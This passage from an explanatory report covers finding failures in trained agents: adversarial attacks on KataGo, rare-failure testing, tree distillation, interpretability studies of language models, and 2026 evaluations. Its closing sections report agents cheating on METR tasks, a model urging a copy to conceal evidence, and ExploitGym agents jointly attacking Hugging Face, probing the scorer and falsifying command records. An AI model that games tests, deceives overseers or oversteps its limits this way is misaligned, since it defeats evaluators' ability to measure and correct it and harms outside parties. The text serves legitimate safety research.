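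| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Won by the adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
| Transformer program | ring | 65,536 | 78 |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could take one back. A rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that had seemed dead survives.

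All three defences failed, though not completely. The adversaries generally needed more training than before, and some won less often when KataGo searched more. One ring adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits but only 27 per cent at 65,536, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. After each round of the arms race, KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against, given a modest amount of search, but the next adversary would make a ring of a slightly different size or put different stones inside it. A person who understands the trap finds these variants about equally easy to handle, whereas the defended networks seem to have learned each one more or less separately.

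In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually give the defence enough examples to generalise from.

### What is known of the cause

None of these attacks required knowing why KataGo misjudges rings. In a comment under the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported that KataGo goes wrong when the surrounding group links back to itself, but copes well with similar positions in which that group has a break. He thought the convolutional network might be the cause. In a simplified version of this idea, the network judges a group by moving along it from stone to stone and counting the free points until it reaches the end, which a ring does not have.

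If this explanation were right, a network that isn't limited to small neighbourhoods should not have the same weakness. But the transformer program, which has no such limit, lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary trained further against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. One commenter on *Beyond the board*, a summary of the work on defences, had suspected convolutions and withdrew the idea after this result, though he noticed that the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. An agent that plays only against copies of itself may settle on a faulty way of judging groups, because its opponent judges them in the same way and never exploits the error.

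Wang and colleagues also looked at the network's internal activity. They took positions with a ring and changed a stone or two to break the ring without changing the best moves or the fate of any group. The network's evaluation often changed dramatically. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board. Moving a stone had no such effect when the ring was already broken. The same channels also differed between the original network and one trained on ring positions.

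That is a good clue about where to look, but it falls well short of a mechanistic account. The researchers compared activity and did not report switching these channels off or forcing them to other values. They think the root cause may lie in earlier layers, and they suggest the channels as a target for repair. None of the three later defences used the channels. Two changed the training using examples of the failure, and the third, a transformer, tested a guess about the architecture that turned out to be wrong. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers knew which kernels carried the plan and could partly fix a failure by strengthening them. Nobody has yet shown that understanding KataGo's internals helps to repair it, though little effort seems to have gone into trying.

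### Why average return hid the flaw

A program that plays against itself wins half its games even if it misjudges rings badly, because both copies share the flaw. Self-play games also rarely contain the trap, because neither copy tries to build one. Playing other programs wouldn't have helped much, since ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero have the same weakness. People in computer Go had noticed some years earlier that such networks misjudge large looping groups, but had not turned this into a way of winning. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the flaw between KataGo's release in 2019 and their own attack, although many enthusiasts and professionals used the program.

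The same thing can happen with any agent that developers judge by its average score. If an agent fails in one episode out of 100,000, its average return barely changes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that research papers usually report average return, but an operator may care about the user who is served worst or the object a robot handles worst.

Testing at random is also unlikely to find the failure. If each episode fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent tests is

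$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-pn}$$

If the failure probability p is 1 in 100,000, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. For a 95 per cent chance, the developer needs about 3/p tests, or 300,000. If all 10,000 tests pass, the developer can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the true rate. If people then use the agent for a million episodes, they should expect about ten failures.

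This calculation assumes that the agent meets the same mixture of situations in use as in testing. The assumption fails when someone deliberately creates situations that would otherwise be rare. Rings almost never arose in KataGo's normal games, but an expert who knew about them produced one in game after game.

### Testing where failures are likely

In 2018 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a way to find rare failures sooner and still estimate how often they happen. Their method tests the agent mostly in situations where it seems likely to fail, then corrects for having chosen them. Let p(x) be the probability of starting situation x in normal use, q(x) the probability with which the tester chooses it, and c(x) equal to 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate over n tests is

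$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c(x_i)$$

Suppose a driving agent crashes only on icy roads, which make up 1 in 1,000 of its episodes, and it crashes in 1 in 100 of those. The overall rate is again 1 in 100,000. Ten thousand random tests would include about ten icy roads and probably no crash. Ten thousand tests on icy roads alone would produce about 100 crashes. The tester then weights each crash by a thousandth, because ice was a thousand times more common in the tests than it really is, and this gives the correct estimate of 1 in 100,000.

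It is hard to know in advance which situations will make an agent fail. The final agent fails too rarely to provide examples, so Uesato and colleagues used weaker versions of it, saved earlier in training, which failed much more often. They trained a separate network on those failures to predict which situations were dangerous, and used its predictions to choose the tests. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this found failures and estimated their rates several orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

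This method works only if the final agent still fails for some of the same reasons as its predecessors. The KataGo experiments suggest that this is true of some earlier versions and not others. The strongest ring adversary also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but poorly on a much earlier one. Attacks that worked on that early version worked poorly on later ones. After watching the games, the team's Go expert thought the early version was no better at seeing the trap, but made more unnecessary defensive moves, which happened to save it. A predictor trained on that version alone might have steered testers away from rings. The correction in the formula can't compensate for this, because it is valid only if every situation in which the agent might fail has some chance of being tested.

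A search also needs a reliable measure of failure. Go has one, since both players can count the board. A search for low scores on a faulty reward would miss every case in which the agent is rewarded for doing the wrong thing. A tester who relied on Robometer, for instance, would have seen high scores for the wrong drawer. The search can also vary only what the tester lets it vary. It could discover that CoinRun agents ignore a moved coin, but only if it is allowed to move coins.

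A search for failures that finds none is weak evidence of safety, as attacks on KataGo show. An adversary trained against the final version won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but stalled at 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. A developer who had trained only that adversary might have concluded that KataGo was nearly safe with enough visits, but another adversary beat the same version in 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Three earlier versions also seemed to resist attack until a later adversary beat them all. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training, which means that the adversaries, like the agent, were imperfectly optimised.

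### Replacing the network with a tree

To rule out a failure, someone has to cover every situation, including those that no test has reached. This is very hard to do for a large network but much easier for a *decision tree*, which chooses an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published a method called VIPER that trains a tree to imitate a network:

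1. Let the trained network act, and record each state together with the action it chooses.
2. Fit a tree to the recordings.
3. Let the tree act. Its mistakes take it into states that the network never reached, so record what the network would have done there.
4. Add these states to the recordings, fit a new tree and repeat. Keep the tree that performs best.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive. If Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the return from following the network, the weight is

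$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The weight is close to zero in the middle of an empty room, where every move leads to about the same return, and large at the edge of a pit, where one move loses everything. A small tree has room for only a few questions, and the weights make it more likely that those questions will deal with the edge of the pit.

Each route through the finished tree ends in a leaf, which names one action. The states that reach a given leaf form a region defined by a short list of conditions, such as "the ball is to the left of the paddle" and "the ball is moving down". The action is the same throughout the region, so if the rules of the game are simple, a program called a solver can work out whether any state in it leads to a loss. The solver doesn't have to try the states one at a time, which would be impossible when positions and speeds can take any value. Neural networks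 allow a similar analysis, but every unit that can switch on or off may split a region in two, and the number of cases soon becomes unmanageable.

Bastani and colleagues applied this to a simplified version of Pong with a single paddle. Because a game of Pong has no fixed length, they set out to prove that whenever the ball starts within a certain range of positions and speeds, the paddle returns it and the ball comes back into the same range. If this is true, the tree can never lose a game that starts in that range. The solver's first useful result was a counterexample, a starting state from which the paddle missed. They eventually obtained a version for which the proof succeeded. Either outcome helps a developer, because a counterexample is a concrete failure that anyone can replay.

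### How long the tree has to be

The size of the smallest decision tree that plays well directly measures how long a readable account of the policy must be, at least for readers willing to follow a tree. In the Pong and pole-balancing tasks that Bastani and colleagues tried, trees earned as much reward as the networks they copied. But these trees received object positions as numbers instead of extracting them from images.

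The grid agent shows how much depends on what a tree may ask about. Suppose it moves sideways until it is in the goal's column, then up or down. If the tree can ask whether the goal is to the left, to the right or above, it needs three questions and four leaves, however large the grid. Now suppose it can only compare one coordinate at a time with a fixed number, as in "is the agent's column greater than 5?" It then has to find out which column the agent is in before it can tell which side the goal is on. A tree of this kind for an n by n grid can be built with

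$$2(n^2 - 1)$$

leaves, which is 240 for the 11 by 11 grid and 19,998 for a 100 by 100 one. The policy has not become any more complicated. The tree is long because it lacks a question that people would think of at once.

For the first claim, this means a long tree does not prove that a policy is hard to understand, since somebody may find a better set of questions. In Go, one useful question would be whether a group of stones forms a ring, which nobody can tell from a small set of points on the board. A person has to supply that question or find it in the network, so the method no longer avoids interpretation.

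In 2025 Hector Kohler and colleagues distilled expert networks for many tasks into several kinds of small program and measured how easily someone could follow each one. Programs that were easier to follow sometimes achieved equal or higher returns. No single kind of program gave the best balance of return and readability on every task. These results concern tasks for which a small program is worth trying, so they are weak evidence about Go or a language model.

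A proof about a tree does not apply to the network it imitates. In the earlier example with 1,000 states and ten arbitrary mistakes, a tree that had learned only the optimal rule would agree with the agent in 99 per cent of states and contain none of its failures. Small trees are likely to miss such mistakes, because irregular exceptions take many leaves to describe and seldom affect the return. An auditor can still try the tree's counterexamples on the network, and some may make it fail too. But a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree instead of the network and accept any loss of return.

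## Language-model agents: experiments with known flaws

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights and learned from reward alone, but a language model can already write when its reinforcement learning begins. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, which produces a *base model*. Before starting reinforcement learning, they usually also apply *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations or worked solutions.

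The terms used for the grid agent also apply to language-model agents. The state is all the text in the model's context, including its instructions, what it has written so far and what its tools have returned. Each action is a token, though it is often simpler to treat a whole tool call, such as clicking a link on a web page, as one action. The state grows with every step, so a web agent is almost never in the same state twice.

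Pretraining complicates both claims. Much of what makes the agent hard to understand, and some of its faults, may already be present in the base model. But pretraining also helps researchers, because they can compare the network just before and just after reinforcement learning.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for ten published models and seven training algorithms. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. Even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model for more than 8,000 steps, 86 per cent of the weights were unchanged.

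The changed weights lay in nearly every matrix of the network, and the changes to each matrix had almost full rank, so no small set of patterns could summarise them. When the researchers repeated the training and let only those weights change, they got nearly the same model, with over 90 per cent of the weights identical and accuracy at least as good.

They think so few weights change because the model trains on text it was already likely to write. Two further comparisons support this. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91 per cent of the weights unchanged. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two given answers, left under 8 per cent unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own.

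Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, showed that the number of weights that appear unchanged depends on how computers store them. The usual 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.008, so a much smaller update to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues had also treated two weights as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001, which would hide an 8 per cent change in a weight of 0.0001. Using a measure that accounts for the size of each weight, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged. Most of this apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, so many of the weights that appeared unchanged had been receiving updates too small to store.

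The changes were more consistent in location than in number. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms, and the changed weights overlapped more than expected by chance. The changes tended to fall outside the weights that carry each matrix's strongest patterns. Training only the weights that carry those patterns gave the worst results, while training only weak weights outside them closely followed ordinary training.

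The change is still hard to interpret. Five per cent of a seven-billion-weight model is 350 million weights, about 270 times as many as the whole Sokoban network has. It would help much more if reinforcement learning changed only a few mechanisms, even if that involved changing many weights.

### New mechanisms or old ones

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to rebuild a trained model from its base model and a few extra parts. They studied *thinking models*, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and proceeded in three steps:

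1. They recorded the thinking model's activity for each sentence of its reasoning and compressed the recordings with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes each pattern of activity using a few entries from a fixed dictionary. With only 5 to 15 entries, most corresponded to recognisable kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result.
2. For each kind of step, they found a vector that makes the base model's next token more like the thinking model's when added to its activity. Adding a vector in this way is called *steering*.
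3. They let the base model write. Wherever the thinking model would have chosen a different token, they used its activity to identify the kind of step and steered the base model with the matching vector.

They scored this hybrid by how much of the gap in accuracy it closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{thinking}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

On a set of school mathematics problems, one base model got 71.5 per cent right, the thinking model 93.4 and the hybrid 90.7, so the hybrid recovered about 88 per cent of the gap. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, recovery averaged 76 per cent, although the researchers steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. Recovery averaged about 11 per cent for five models trained wholly or partly to imitate worked reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly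 teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model can already carry out, while imitation teaches it new ones.

Recovery depended on the choice of vector. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, it fell from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent when the researchers chose the kind of step at random. With random vectors of the same size, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone.

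However, the hybrid uses the finished thinking model at every token to set where to steer and in which direction. The experiment shows that the base model can take the steps when steered, but doesn't explain how the thinking model directs them, which is what reinforcement learning supposedly taught. On harder mathematics, the hybrids of the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning closed only 49 to 60 per cent of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues also accept that the low figure for imitation could reflect a failure to find the right vectors.

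It can be hard to say whether fine-tuning has given a model a new mechanism or a new use for an old one. One example is *backtracking*, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a vector for backtracking computed from a base model closely resembled one computed from the corresponding reasoning model, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Either vector could make the reasoning model backtrack, but neither had this effect on the base model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have attached a new response to information that the base model already represented.

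Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked more directly for new parts. They trained copies of one mathematics model, some by imitation and others by GRPO, and every 100 steps they mapped the attention heads involved in reasoning. Imitation brought many additional heads into use, and most stayed. Under GRPO, fewer heads came into use, they came and went as the reward fluctuated, and few remained at the end. They infer that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways.

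Their tests of what the heads do gave less clear results. They took heads that had become active early in a GRPO run and changed their strength in the original model. Strengthening the heads raised the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 56 to 60, but halving their strength raised it to 63. In a separate test on a 1.5-billion-weight model trained by imitation, switching off the supposed reasoning heads lowered its score on a 2024 competition from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one question out of 30. Doing the same in a 7-billion-weight model raised its score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. A head becoming active during training is therefore weak evidence that the trained model needs it.

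On the first claim, these studies suggest that reinforcement learning often adds less to the difficulty of understanding an agent than pretraining does. That helps researchers explain what reinforcement learning changed, but they would still have to understand the base model to explain the whole policy.

### Whether training taught the use of a tool

An agent that gets better at a task with a tool may have learned to use the tool, or may simply have become better at the task. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects. The researchers used GRPO to train two models that answer questions about detailed images and can enlarge part of an image before answering. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. At 21 points in training, they tested each model with and without the tool.

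If A_with and A_without are the two accuracies, the tool's effect at time t is the gap G(t) = A_with(t) − A_without(t). The improvement with the tool then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{with}}(t) - A_{\text{with}}(0) = \bigl[A_{\text{without}}(t) - A_{\text{without}}(0)\bigr] + \bigl[G(t) - G(0)\bigr]$$

Suppose accuracy rises from 50 to 70 per cent with the tool and from 48 to 64 per cent without it. The model has improved by 16 points in general, and the tool's effect has grown by 4, from 2 points to 6.

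Changes in the tool's effect made up 30 per cent of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL, which had not been trained with the tool before, and 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL, which had. These figures measure the size of the changes, not their direction. For Qwen3-VL the tool's effect shrank, because accuracy without the tool rose faster than accuracy with it. As a check, Ma and colleagues ran the same training without the tool, and both models reached almost the same tool-free accuracy as when they trained with it.

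They then divided the gap into questions the model got right only when the tool was available and questions it got wrong only when the tool was available. Training steadily reduced the second group. The first group stopped growing in one model and shrank in the other, partly because the models could answer more questions unaided. On the questions a model still couldn't answer without the tool, training made its tool calls only slightly more successful.

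The researchers also examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed both before and after training. The model never used the tool on 271 of them. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that it should have used the tool on 82. It did use the tool on the other 99 of the 370. On 52 of those, it enlarged the wrong part of the image. On 37, it enlarged the right part, which showed enough to answer the question, but still answered wrongly.

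These failures look like imperfect optimisation, because the reward favoured correct answers and using the tool better would probably have produced more of them. A bonus for calling the tool mainly changed how often the models called it, and did not lastingly improve their performance on the difficult questions. Ma and colleagues found all this by testing the same model under two conditions and reading its attempts, without examining its internal activity.

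### Following a wrong hint

A language model will often give up a correct answer if the user adds "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used this known flaw to find out what each stage of training contributes. They tested models on multiple-choice questions with four kinds of misleading cue: a suggestion from the user, a false record of the model's earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example with the wrong answer marked as correct.

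For each question that a model answered correctly without the cue, the researchers checked whether adding the cue made it switch to the wrong option. They then used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible, replacing each head's activity with its activity on the same question without the cue. In three models, patching eight heads together reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switches across all four kinds of cue, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent. In two of the models, the researchers also left out one kind of cue when choosing the heads, and those heads still reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the switches caused by the omitted cue.

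Base models also followed cues when the researchers presented the questions as plain text, although people often blame this flaw on training that rewards agreement with the user. In chat format, base models seemed resistant only because most of them could hardly answer the questions, so they had few correct answers to give up. On matched questions in plain text, later training significantly reduced the tendency in four of six models.

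Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 general examples, none containing a cue, made it follow cues in chat format at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code had nearly the same effect. The flaw therefore doesn't require a reward for flattery or training data that encourages it.

Reinforcement learning made models more susceptible to misleading cues in 12 of 13 comparisons by Gupta and colleagues. They tested models from just before and just after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, showed no change, but its weights had moved 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-weight model in the same family.

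To find out how this happened, they ran each model with the *attention patterns* that the other produced on the same question, in six middle layers. These patterns determine how much each head takes from each earlier token. When the cue was a user's suggestion, the swap moved each model's susceptibility 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's. Much of the change therefore seems to be in which parts of the text the model uses.

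Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that the middle layers must have more than twice the effect of any control set. In one model family the middle layers failed this test, because some random sets of layers had as large an effect. Those sets included a layer containing one of the heads that the cue acts through. The researchers then planned a second round with 20 random sets per family, all excluding that layer, and none moved the model more than 30 per cent of the way. This supports their explanation, though they decided to exclude the layer after seeing the first results.

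A reward for correct answers gives no credit for adopting a wrong hint, so an error in the reward is unlikely to explain the increase. If few training questions contained misleading hints, the reward would have done little to discourage following them, and the flaw would be closer to misgeneralisation. The experiments locate much of the change but don't show why this kind of training produces it.

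Asking each question with and without a cue would have been enough to discover the flaw. Looking inside the model also showed that several biases that seemed separate share a cause, which matters to a developer deciding what to repair. However, the evidence is mostly from multiple-choice questions, and the same attention heads play only a modest part when the model answers in its own words.

### Buttons that are not there

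Explaining a mistake is harder when an agent acts over many steps. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on a real web page. Over 300 episodes, 32.6 per cent of the 2,071 actions it chose weren't on the list. For example, it chose to type into a search box that didn't exist.

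A short program can detect this failure by checking the list, without anyone inspecting the network, so it is a good case for testing whether inspection can explain a failure. Aghzal and colleagues trained probes on the agent's internal activity just before it began to write. Given one invalid and one valid action, the best probe would rate the invalid one as more likely to be invalid about 80 per cent of the time. The activity therefore contained some warning of the failure before the agent wrote any of the action.

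They also steered the agent along a direction that a probe had found. The best version corrected 85 per cent of invalid actions but made 7 per cent of valid ones invalid. In 1,000 actions with the original error rate, this would cut invalid actions from 326 to about 96. A corrected action exists on the page, but it may still be the wrong thing to do.

This repair is useful, but it isn't a mechanistic account. When the researchers changed the text format of the action list, the probes became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect, so the direction they had found depended partly on how the prompt was written.

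Attempts to trace the error to particular parts of the network did much worse. The best combination of changes to attention heads and other components corrected 8.9 per cent of invalid actions but made 2.4 per cent of valid ones invalid. Because there are about twice as many valid actions as invalid ones, the net effect would be only about 13 fewer invalid actions per 1,000 actions. Changing single components could make the agent produce invalid actions, but these were often strings of meaningless characters, unlike the plausible search boxes it normally invented.

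The methods that worked on chess puzzles and multiple-choice questions compare two nearly identical inputs, but on web pages a valid action and an invalid one usually come from different sites, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matching pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list, but the agent invented an action only 38 per cent of the time. The removal also changed the rest of the episode, so later steps could not be compared. The agent's source of information varied too. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its record of past actions when the researchers corrupted the list.

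They also tried a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on ordinary text, but the entries that best distinguished valid from invalid actions had no obvious connection with the error. An autoencoder trained on recordings of agents might do better. The study shows that researchers can predict and reduce a failure without knowing how the network produces it. It covers only one model and one kind of mistake, so it doesn't establish that agent failures in general are hard to explain.

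### What inspection adds to testing

Unlike a typical auditor of a new model, the researchers in all these experiments knew what the failure was before they looked inside. A *planted-flaw audit* is closer to a real audit because one team builds a flaw into a model and other teams have to find it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an audit in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues published the work in 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes it in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. More than one team found the flaw, and some of those teams made productive use of interpretability tools. Amodei doesn't compare them with teams that lacked the tools, so his account shows that the tools can help in an audit, but not that they were necessary. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies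 the same format to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Ordinary tests are least trustworthy for this kind of flaw because the model distorts its scores.

Amodei's case for inspection rests largely on flaws of this kind. He argues that testers can't rely on a model's behaviour to show whether it deceives people, because a deceptive model may behave well while being watched. He compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. He also argues that developers can find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, only by trial and error, whereas someone who understood the network might be able to block all of them systematically.

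Amodei hoped that developers would eventually be able to give a model a scan, like a medical one, with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, though he expected a reliable scan to take five to ten years. In one medium-sized model, Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts people can recognise. He thought even a small model might contain a billion.

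A partial reading of a model can reveal a fault but can't rule out others, and developers need that assurance before they release the model. Aghzal and colleagues cite an objection by Orgad and others that few findings from mechanistic interpretability have led to concrete improvements in performance. Amodei acknowledges that even if researchers had found every concept and circuit in a network, there would still be a gap between identifying its contents and making practical use of them. He presents the audit as an early attempt to close that gap.

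The argument about deception doesn't apply equally to every failure. The corner-seeking maze agent and KataGo did not conceal their faults, so a tester who created the right situation could see them. More varied tests may well be the most efficient way to find failures like these. But adding more tests of the same kind may not help if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

Inspection also depends on behaviour more than this argument suggests. Aghzal and colleagues needed examples of valid and invalid clicks to train a probe for invalid clicks, and they got these from the list of actions. Researchers training a probe for deception would need examples they already knew were deceptive. They would also have to trust the probe to work on deception unlike those examples, and the web agent's probes got worse when only the format changed. Methods that find features without labelled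 examples avoid part of this problem, but researchers still have to test what each feature does.

A fair comparison would give teams of similar skill the same time with the same models, but let only some teams see the internals. Some models should have no planted flaw, so that the organisers could count false alarms as well as discoveries. Even then, a deliberately planted flaw may be easier to find than one left by imperfect optimisation. Whoever plants it has to train it in consistently enough to know it is there, whereas the mistakes left by imperfect optimisation can be rare, irregular and of a kind nobody has named.

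## Language-model agents in use: what developers and investigators found

Except in audits where someone has planted the flaws, nobody knows in advance which faults a model has. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators described several unplanted failures in some of the most capable agents yet built. They relied mostly on the agents' actions and *chains of thought*, the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers or acts.

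### Three scores for one model

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, tried in June to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. METR usually measures a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

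Sol often passed these tasks by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

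| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95 per cent interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as success | over 270 | – |

The same attempts can give very different results depending on how cheating is counted. If a model tries ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two, its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if the cheated attempts are left out. For Sol, leaving them out also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of its three estimates for Sol robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

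None of the three numbers shows what the policy has learned. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because it may have taken a shortcut on a task it could do. Excluding the cheated attempts is fair only if those tasks were no harder than the others. Counting them as successes measures how often the model passes by any means. Researchers could learn more by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again, which would show whether Sol cheats only when it is stuck. The result might not apply to other tests, because METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

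OpenAI also told METR about incidents of misbehaviour, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these, because it suggested OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. But METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR says that distinguishing a safer model from one whose faults are better hidden requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't provide.

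OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into in the specified way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them ended up sharing a message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95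 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of Sol.

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. They published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had over 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its full chain of thought. To study motives, they had a language model label the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

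| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. About 60 per cent of the agents were labelled as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 per cent as mainly seeking solutions or transcripts. But the two motives were often hard to separate, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

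The agents could already produce the flags without using the specified flaw. They had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained without that flaw. OpenAI had not included this check, so an agent would have received full marks for submitting its flag, and the attack gained nothing.

This is a problem for predicting an agent's behaviour from its objective, as the visitor did on the drive to the airport. Someone who knew exactly how OpenAI scored ExploitGym would have expected the agents to submit their flags and stop. To predict the attack, they would also have needed to know what scoring rule the agents had inferred, which they could have learned from the transcripts but not from the reward function.

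The pursuit of a high score also does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of scoring well, because the results would help other agents. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that training led agents to treat requests on the board as instructions, their cooperation was a form of misgeneralisation. This question was outside the scope that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI.

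The agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," and carried on. Another recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. It is therefore unlikely that the agents acted as they did because they misunderstood their instructions.

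### How reliable the transcripts are

The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check showed that these covered only about 30 per cent of the attack. OpenAI then provided a much broader set. To test it, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and could trace 93 of them to the exact action that had sent them. They estimate that the final set contains slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

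In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of a command or its output, apparently to see whether they could deceive the scorer. All the examples found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators' first search for deception had missed them, and the investigators can't rule out subtler ones.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of Sol, which was also the model behind some of the attackers. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described a malicious act without making clear that the act was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they say they might not have noticed if Sol had misled them.

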